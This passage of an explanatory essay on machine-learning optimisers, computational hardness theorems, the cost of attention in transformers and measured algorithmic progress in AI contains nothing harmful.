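| Wen and colleagues (2026), with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

Some studies in the table count training tokens and others count compute. None goes above 1.5 billion parameters, and extrapolating to larger models is risky. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate curve to each optimiser's results, then refitted it with one training run left out at a time. One of AdamW's constants came out at 4,966, give or take 4,612. Predictions about whether Muon's advantage will last at larger sizes therefore deserve little confidence.

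Direct tests on larger models are more useful but less tightly controlled. Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and Muon with Hyperball finished with an error 0.04 lower than AdamW's. They picked the settings for both runs by hand.

In the largest published comparison, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower error than AdamW on both. On the 30-billion model, with equal batch sizes, Muon raised the average mathematics score from 79.7 to 82.5 and left the coding average unchanged. On the 72-billion model, where Muon used batches twice as large, the coding average rose from 59.0 to 63.5 but mathematics fell from 84.0 to 80.8. Muon's advantage persists well beyond 1.5 billion parameters. The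 paper doesn't give the compute-equivalent gain, but the mixed test scores suggest it is modest.

Khona and colleagues also found that Muon works better than AdamW with large batches. AdamW got worse when they raised the batch size above their standard 25 million tokens, while Muon and SOAP still trained well at up to 100 million. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) had reported the same pattern in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Larger batches let a company spread each step over more chips and take fewer steps, so training finishes sooner even if the total compute is the same.

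Developers have adopted Muon without a precise figure for its savings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes its use in Alibaba's Qwen series. Companies that pay for their own training runs have a strong incentive to drop a method that doesn't work, so their use of Muon is decent evidence that it saves something at large scale.

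The gains also look like constant factors. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) modelled error as a power of compute for three optimisers and found almost the same exponent for each, about 0.05. To reach a chosen error, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as an improved version of Muon. The data show no saving that grows as the problem gets harder, as Nesterov's improvement from κ to √κ does.

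### How weak baselines inflate the claims

Optimiser research is very easy to get wrong because error falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that if error falls only as the 0.05 power of compute, a 2% difference in error corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. A slightly bad learning rate for AdamW can therefore make a rival optimiser look like a major breakthrough.

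Many papers that compared new optimisers with AdamW ran AdamW at the learning rate from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues' 2025 study found that raising this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Several of the papers had claimed a twofold gain, which a researcher could get by tuning the new optimiser and leaving AdamW untuned.

Giving both optimisers the same settings is also unfair. Lion, another alternative to AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while about 0.1 is best for AdamW. Comparing optimisers partway through a run can also mislead, because their ranking often changes as the learning rate falls near the end.

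The same mistake can affect comparisons between versions of Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reported that a change to Muon's weight decay reached the same error 30% faster when both versions used identical settings. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) repeated the comparison on small models and at first found a larger gain of 1.52. Most of that gain disappeared once each version had its own best settings. A small advantage remained in all four repeated runs at the smallest size and grew with model size, so the change seems to be a real but minor improvement.

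Tuning also uses compute, which most published gains don't include. The AlgoPerf benchmark accounts for it by requiring each optimiser to use one fixed group of settings on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, and measures how long each takes to reach a target. In the latest results, published in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026), a variant of AdamW came first, a well-tuned and nearly standard AdamW second, and Muon sixth. However, Muon had often just missed the targets, and making them 12% easier moved it to first place.

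Small experiments can also make Muon look slower than it would in large ones, where its overheads hardly matter. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison that gave both the same amount of data, but AdamW trained the language models in less time. Muon's orthogonalisation took more than half of the training time. The time it takes per step depends on the size of the layers and not on the number of examples, so its share falls as batches get larger. The experiments also support AlgoPerf's warning about tuning. When only one randomly chosen group of settings was tried, Muon fell about 14% short of its best result on average and AdamW about 8%.

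### Two optimisers found by machines

People designed Adam, Shampoo and Muon. Google researchers have also used computers to discover optimisers, with two very different approaches.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched through short programs. The search started from AdamW, made random changes to its code, trained small models with each new version, and kept the versions that worked best. The researchers then removed redundant lines from the winner by hand. The result was Lion:

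w ← w − η(sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Lion's sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount. Like Muon, Lion stores one number per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built *VeLO*, an optimiser that is a trained neural network instead of a formula. It takes statistics about the gradients and outputs the change to make to each parameter. Training it on a large variety of small tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. VeLO needed no learning rate, and on about half of a set of 83 tasks it was at least four times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate.

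VeLO's developers found that it did poorly on models much larger, and training runs much longer, than those it had learned from. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then tested it on an independent benchmark and found that it was no faster than its competitors. It also needed tuning after all, because its results depended on the number of training steps that users specified in advance. Developers of large language models did not adopt it.

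Lion did better. Its inventors reported that it cut compute by up to 5 times on one image-recognition task, and Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on search adverts. But in 2025 Wen and colleagues found that on language models Lion roughly matched a well-tuned AdamW, was at times up to 5% slower, and fell further behind as the models grew. It does still use less memory than AdamW.

The two cases favour short rules over elaborate ones. People could read Lion's formula, remove the parts that did nothing, and apply it to models far larger than those in the search. VeLO's rule was spread over the parameters of a network, and nobody could tell in advance where it would stop working. But neither search produced anything as useful as Muon, which people found by working out what Shampoo does and discarding most of it. AI agents can now attempt that kind of work, and the AI company Prime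 Intellect reports that agents have beaten the best human entry in an optimiser contest by 2%.

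## Whether hardness theorems apply to what AI systems do

The proved limits on optimisers apply only to methods that get information about the error from gradients or other derivatives. Other hardness theorems cover every possible algorithm, and some concern learning, planning and route-finding, which an intelligent system has to do. But most of those theorems are about finding exact answers for the hardest possible inputs, and AI systems can often use approximate answers or avoid those inputs.

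### Training a three-node network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even a tiny neural network can be hard to train. Their network has n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. Deciding whether any choice of weights and thresholds gets every training example right is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and a proposed answer is quick to check.

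They proved this by turning another hard problem, set splitting, into training data. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether items can be coloured red or blue so that no listed group is all one colour. In the simplest version of the proof, each item is an input that can be on or off, and the output node fires only if both hidden nodes do. The network must output yes when every input is off, no when exactly one is on, and yes when the inputs that are on make up a listed group. When an item is on alone, at least one hidden node must not fire, and that node determines the item's colour. If all the items in a group had the same colour, the same hidden node would not fire for any of them alone. Because that node only adds up their effects, it would not fire for the whole group either, and the network would wrongly output no. Weights that fit the training data exist exactly when a valid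 colouring does.

Developers routinely train much larger networks because their problem is easier. Their data is not the hardest possible, they don't need to get every example right, and they can add parameters until a good fit is easy to find. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 small pictures and trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on them. The network learned every label, even though the labels followed no pattern.

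Blum and Rivest showed that a more powerful network can be easier to train. In one variant of their network, the output node fires if exactly one of the two hidden nodes does, and fitting it is also NP-complete. Exactly one hidden node fires when the two nodes' weighted sums, each minus its threshold, have a negative product. Multiplying out that product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single node that also receives the pairwise products can therefore do anything the three-node network can, and linear programming finds its weights quickly. With 100 on-off inputs, the node receives 4,950 such products.

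Learning the rule behind a set of examples can be hard even for a system that can fit them. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and its label depends on whether a secret selection of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues showed in 2017 that the gradient is almost the same whichever bits are in the selection, so gradient descent makes no progress on long strings. Yet Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation, finds the selection from slightly more than 100 examples in about 300,000 steps. If some labels are wrong at random, elimination fails too, and nobody knows a fast method.

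Text and images are much easier to learn by gradient descent. A model that has learned only which words often occur together makes fewer errors than one that has learned nothing, so it can improve in stages. By contrast, a model that knows all but one of the secretly selected bits does no better than guessing.

### Ways round a hardness result

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start, is a standard example of an NP-hard problem. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case for n cities. For 85,900 cities, that number has nearly 26,000 digits. But Gwern notes that a solver has found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 points in a chip layout. It took about 136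 years of processor time, shared among many machines.

Gwern also points to planning problems that engineers translate into satisfiability problems with millions of variables and conditions. Trying every assignment for a million variables would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, but solvers handle many such problems routinely because the conditions in real planning problems let them rule out huge numbers of assignments at once.

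But typical cases can also be hard. Random 3-SAT problems tend to be hardest when there are about 4.26 conditions per variable, the ratio at which they switch from usually having a solution to usually having none. Near that ratio, good solvers can fail to prove that a problem has no solution, even when it has fewer than a thousand variables. Modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard in almost every case.

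If an exact answer takes too long to find, an approximate one may be nearly as good. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. The best proven guarantee for travelling salesman problems of this general kind is only that the route will be at most about 50% longer than the shortest, so the guarantee is a very poor guide to actual results.

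Some problems are also hard to approximate. Setting each variable in a 3-SAT problem by tossing a coin satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, since each condition with three different variables fails in only one of eight cases. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every condition. The largest group of people in a network who all know each other is much harder to approximate. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee finding a group even 1% as large.

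Randomness can also help. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by trying random numbers against it, and each round has at most a one-in-four chance of missing a non-prime. After 40 rounds, the chance of a mistake is below one in 10²⁴, less than the chance of a hardware fault. But randomness probably cannot make exponential problems easy. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI proved one of the main conjectures in this area, that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Most theorists think something similar is true of computing time.

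Special structure often saves far more. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give the example of 100 on-off switches and a list of rules about them. Trying every setting takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the switches fall into two groups of 50 and no rule mentions both groups, solving them separately takes 2⁵⁰ steps per group, which cuts the total by a factor of more than 500 trillion.

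Structure can also help when a problem doesn't split neatly. Finding a route that visits every junction in a road network exactly once is NP-hard, but if the roads cross only at junctions, the exponent in the running time falls from about n to about √n, where n is the number of junctions. For 10,000 junctions, that is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Brunner and colleagues show that if the 1990 conjecture they favour is true, the exponent can't fall much further, so even the easier version becomes too hard on large enough networks.

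Finally, engineers can change the problem. Gwern gives two examples: a self-driving car can measure distances with lasers instead of working them out from camera images, and a warehouse can have lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their position. A system that can choose its own tools can change the problem more easily than one taking an exam.

The same distinction explains why hardness theorems were a poor guide to how well computers would play board games. The theorems concern perfect play on boards of unlimited size, whereas a program needs only to play better than its opponent on an ordinary board. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that people who work on hard problems need not fear for their jobs, because some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers. Gwern replied that chess and Go are computationally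 hard in this sense, and computers already beat everyone at both.

### Protein folding before and after AlphaFold

Naam listed some cases of protein folding among the real problems that are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1998 researchers proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-complete even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid.

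Teams in CASP, a contest held every two years, predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. For the hardest group of proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Thompson and colleagues measured a gain of 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the rise from 2018 to 2020 would have taken about 20,000 times more computing power. The actual increase for AlphaFold 2 was far smaller, and most of the improvement came from a better network design.

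AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins found in nature without solving the NP-complete problem. Evolution has selected these proteins to fold quickly and reliably, so they are very far from the worst case. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 known structures. It compares each protein with related ones in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together are often close together in the folded shape. Its predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, as we would expect if it relies on these comparisons.

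### Is human-like AI provably out of reach?

The strongest formal claim that AI faces a hardness barrier comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues. They set out to prove that no feasible method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data.

They imagined an engineer with access to examples of human behaviour, drawn from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ for those that would be human-like in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

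Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small advantage that must not shrink too quickly as situations get larger. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method, randomised or not, can always find such a program when one exists, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution.

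Their proof uses a 2022 result that it is hard to tell whether some short program fits a given set of data perfectly or every short program does about as badly as guessing. A method that could learn human-like behaviour from any D would distinguish these two cases. Someone could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat guessing, then some short program must fit the data perfectly.

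The theorem is impressive because it requires so little of the engineer's program. However, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about D, the distribution of situations and behaviours. The theorem shows that no fast method works for every such distribution, including artificial ones that encode hard problems. Van Rooij and colleagues draw a conclusion about the particular distribution that humans produce. To reach it from the theorem, they would have to assume that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst distribution, which they didn't show.

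Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", since a theorem about human behaviour has to use some property of it. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of actual learning systems, which learn some patterns much more easily than others. A system whose biases suit human behaviour could learn it quickly and still fail on most other distributions.

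Guerzhoy is right. Nothing in the proof is specific to humans, so we could relabel the behaviours "spam" and "not spam" and conclude that no one can build a spam filter. Not knowing the distribution of human behaviour may prevent an engineer from designing a method for it in advance, but it is no reason to think the distribution is the worst possible one. Language models already predict human text far better than guessing does, which is strong evidence that human text is not a worst case. Their success doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about growth as situations get larger, and it doesn't prove that machine learning can reproduce everything people do.

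### The cost of attention

Current AI systems do run into one hardness result in their everyday work. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention lets each token draw on information from the others. Every token has three lists of numbers, which researchers call its query, key and value. The output for token i is

Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ),

an average of all the values vⱼ, with the most weight on tokens whose keys kⱼ best match the query qᵢ. Direct calculation compares every query with every key, so a text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons. For 1,000 tokens that is a million, and for a million tokens it is a trillion. Language models that look only backwards need about half as many.

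In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that how fast attention over n tokens can be approximated depends on the size of the numbers involved. They considered lists of numbers whose length grows with log n, and called the largest number in them B. If B grows more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in nearly linear time. If B reaches a certain multiple of √log n, any algorithm needs close to n² steps, assuming a conjecture about 3-SAT and its relatives. Size matters because small numbers make attention a fairly even average, which a few summary statistics can capture. Larger numbers allow attention to concentrate on a token's single best match, and finding that match among n candidates seems to require looking at nearly all of them.

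The earlier proof of the limit on attention assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026 by the same algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that the limit also follows from a conjecture about orthogonal vectors. Suppose we have two lists of n documents each, and we want to find a document from each list that share no words. The conjecture is that no algorithm is much faster than comparing all n² pairs, even when the vocabulary is only a large multiple of log n words.

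*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains why this conjecture survived. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for satisfiability, but the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to give a fast one for orthogonal vectors. The paper also proves, without assuming any conjecture, that exhaustive search is nearly the best possible for circuits with a fixed number of layers and somewhat larger vocabularies. The limit on attention therefore has decent support, though less than it seemed to have a few months earlier.

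In 2024 Alman and Hantao Yu extended the argument to systems that replace attention altogether. If the conjecture holds, any model that runs in much less than n² time will fail to find the most similar pair in some sets of n documents, whereas a standard transformer can find it in every set.

Special structure helps less here than elsewhere. Huang and Chen found an algorithm whose running time, for lists of d numbers, grows roughly as n to the power 2 − 2/(k + 1), where k is half of d, rounded down. The time is nearly linear with two or three numbers per list, and the exponent is 4/3 with four or five. Language models commonly use 128 numbers per list, which gives an exponent of 1.97. For n = 1 million tokens, the algorithm would be only about 1.5 times faster than a quadratic one, before counting the overhead of a more complicated method.

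The limit matters mainly for long texts. In a standard transformer of width d, each layer uses about 24d² operations per token for its ordinary matrix multiplications, and attention adds about 2nd on average for a text of n tokens. At a width of 8,192, attention takes about 8% as many operations as the rest on a text of 8,000 tokens, an equal number at about 98,000 tokens, and ten times as many at a million. Even at that length, the compute needed grows quadratically rather than exponentially, so ten times more compute allows a text about three times as long.

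Developers have several ways to reduce the cost:

| Method | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Memory and time, by moving less data around the chip | Nothing, but the number of comparisons still grows as n² |
| Random approximation, as in Performer | Time grows in proportion to n | Accuracy, especially when attention should focus on one token |
| Sliding window | Each token looks back at, say, only the last 4,096 | Direct access to anything earlier |
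| Fixed-size memory | The cost per token stays constant | Exact recall of long texts |

The last loss is unavoidable, and proving this requires no unproven conjecture, because a memory of m bits has only 2ᵐ possible states and so can't distinguish all the texts longer than m bits. Many developers compromise by combining methods. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses full attention in one layer out of four and a fixed-size memory in the others, which cuts the quadratic part of the computation by a factor of four but doesn't remove it.

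### What the 2026 proofs changed

In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two points, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes NP-hard as soon as a few rules must be broken. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always tell a puzzle with enough colours where 99% of the rules can hold at once from one where only 1% can. This holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

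Aaronson explains that for many optimisation problems, this makes it NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those from a standard technique called semidefinite programming. In maximum cut, for example, the task is to divide a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

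If P and NP differ, no future AI system will find a fast method with a better worst-case guarantee for these problems. That doesn't limit how well a system can do on the networks it is given in practice, where a good heuristic may cut nearly as many links as the best division.

For the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, theorists have found both a better method and its limit. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 takes about n log n operations for n samples. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes slightly fewer. Aaronson gives the new rate as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of 9s is approximate. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes the method as faster in "some VERY theoretical sense", which is reasonable because at that rate it saves about one operation in three trillion on a million samples.

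On 24 November OpenAI published a much larger improvement. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the minimum number of steps for a linear circuit is n times the square root of log n, up to a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log n. In a linear circuit, each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available.

A million is about 2²⁰, so log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the new rate could therefore make the computation at most about 4.5 times faster on a million samples and about 5.5 times faster on a billion. If the new method's constant factor were five times the old one's, the new method would be slower below about 34 million samples. If the constant were ten times as large, the new method would be slower below 2¹⁰⁰ samples, more than any computer could store.

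Several other results from the same autumn show that a better growth rate can make little difference at realistic input sizes. Chukhin reports that Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a faster method for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

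| Problem | Older rate | New rate | Example | Saving before constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1 million numbers | About 1% |
| Subset sum | 2^(0.5n) | 2^(0.49n) | 100 numbers | 2 times |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n√log n | 1 million samples | 4.5 times |
| Matrix multiplication | n³ (ordinary method) | n^2.25 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 512 times |

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the compute in training, is the exception. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's result that 9/4 is the best possible exponent, whereas many theorists had hoped for 2. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, going from the standard exponent of 3 to 9/4 would cut the number of operations by a factor of 512, ignoring constant factors. A saving close to that would transform AI development, but constant factors have always limited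 the gains in practice. By the same count, Volker Strassen's 1969 method could already save a factor of nearly 5, but developers rarely use it to train large models because the extra additions, data movement and rounding errors offset much of the gain.

In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) concludes that most of the new algorithms are "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are so large that the algorithms don't help at any practical input size. The satisfiability algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example.

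Buterin adds that not all of the new results are galactic, and mentions a rumoured, unpublished attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. The attack would reduce the steps needed to find a key from about the square root of the number of possible keys to about the cube root. For a 256-bit key, this is a drop from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, which would still take an enormous amount of computation but would be conceivable. If the attack exists, better mathematics will have removed a barrier that people relied on in practice.

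The new satisfiability algorithm wouldn't speed up every NP-hard problem even if its constants were small. Fortnow points out that it doesn't improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no best algorithm, so self-improvement through better algorithms does not always have to stop at one. His speed-up theorem states that, for some yes-or-no problems, any program can be replaced by a much faster one. If one program takes T steps, another takes only about log T on all but a finite number of inputs. A third program speeds up the second in the same way, and so on forever.

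Blum's proof builds such a problem by numbering all possible programs, then choosing the right answers one input at a time so that they contradict any program that answers too quickly. For input n, program i is too quick if it takes fewer steps than a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, with n − i levels. This minimum is therefore highest for the programs with the lowest numbers.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to run every program on the list up to its allowance and see which ones the answers contradict. The programs at the top of the list take by far the most time to check. A longer program can skip the first 100 by storing in advance which of them ever get contradicted, and on which inputs. Storing the same facts about the first 200 makes it faster still, and because the list is infinite, there is always a faster program that stores more.

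An AI system couldn't use this to keep speeding itself up. To write the faster program, it would have to determine how the programs it skips behave on every future input, which no general procedure can do. Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no program can reliably turn each version into the next. The problems are also artificial, and even the fast versions take far too long to run.

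For search problems whose answers are quick to check, such an endless series can't exist. Levin search already runs within a constant factor of the time taken by any program that solves them, so past a certain point the only improvements left are in the constant. That constant can be enormous, as it is for Levin search, so an AI system could keep reducing it for a very long time.

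## How large past efficiency gains were, and whether they needed scale

Hardness theorems leave room for better algorithms on many problems, and historical data can show how often people have found them. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list.

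They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it gave exact answers and had a lower worst-case growth rate than its predecessors. They then compared each family's average yearly improvement with that of computer chips:

| Problem size | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

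The gains are larger for larger problems, as is usual when growth rates improve. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, the total improvement was 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million items.

Improvement rates varied widely around these medians. Just under half of the families barely improved, even on the largest problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. For example, the obvious way to find the best search tree (an arrangement of items that makes the common ones quick to look up) takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut that to n³, and in the same year two other researchers cut it to n log n, which no exact method has beaten since.

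An algorithm family may have failed to improve because its first algorithm was already optimal, because the problem is intractable, or because few people worked on it. Sherry and Thompson's data don't distinguish between these explanations, so we can't conclude that half of all problems have reached their limits.

The survey eases the worry that algorithms with better growth rates have constant factors too large to be useful, as many of the 2026 algorithms do. In the 65% of families where Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps, constant factors had not systematically grown. Matrix multiplication is an exception, and there may be others among the families where they couldn't count the steps.

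### How researchers measure progress in AI

Researchers measure progress in training neural networks by compute-equivalent gains, because training is not an exact problem with a known growth rate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition by counting the training operations that each of a series of published networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier.

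The 44-fold gain that Wentworth cites comes from comparing AlexNet with the best network from 2019, which needed about 4 passes through the training pictures instead of 90, and half as many operations per pass. If chips followed Moore's law, they became about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

The factor of 44 depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

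Retraining hundreds of old language models at modern sizes would cost far too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred the gain statistically. They collected test results for 231 models published from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

error = A / (N·e^(aY))^α + B / (D·e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and Y is the year of publication, counted from a fixed starting point. The other letters are fitted constants. The terms e^(aY) and e^(bY) represent progress, because they make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

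The fit implied that this compute had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the well-known 22,000-fold gain, which later papers usually cite for the whole period from 2012. Ho and colleagues point out that no two models in the data differ in efficiency by anything close to that much.

Their formula is also based on the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute on every budget. Alternatives they tried, in which the exponents α and β changed over time, predicted unseen results almost as well. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the gains came from a steady stream of new inventions or from a few inventions that saved more as budgets grew.

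### Testing the inventions one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They built a modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, about 100,000 times fewer than the largest Llama 3. They then ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed.

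| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode the order of words | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

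Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the components to car parts. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributed.

Part of the gap between the combined gain and the product of the separate gains may come from how they were measured. The combined gain came from curves fitted to many training runs, while the separate gains came from individual runs. For the four changes made since 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55. The fitted curves gave 1.33, but individual runs gave 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

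Even with generous allowances for better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and other untested changes, the total came to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Why the budget matters

The researchers then trained models of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted 1.9 from each error, because no model can remove some of the unpredictability in text. The remaining error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes had hardly affected the exponent.

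Exponents that differ by so little can produce enormous differences in compute. Suppose that an old method's error falls as C^(−0.06) and a new method's as C^(−0.08), and that they perform equally well with 10¹⁵ operations. On larger budgets, the two methods compare as follows:

| Operations used by the new method | Its error compared with the old method's on the same budget | Operations the old method needs to match it | Compute-equivalent gain |
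|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | The same | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 13% lower | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 24% lower | 10²³ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 34% lower | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

To match the new method, the old method's budget must grow as the new method's budget raised to the power 0.08/0.06, or 4/3. Each thousandfold increase in the new method's budget therefore multiplies the gain by ten. A test of the new method with 10¹⁵ operations would show no benefit, even though the method is the same in every row.

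The measured curves also show a larger gain at lower error. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at an error of 5.3 and 29 times more efficient at 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

The other change that helped more on bigger budgets was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow about equally. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute as runs get larger.

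Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to count doublings. By that count, two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the total. But on a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress might amount to a factor of only about 20, less than chips gain in ten years of Moore's law.

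### The rate depends on the starting point

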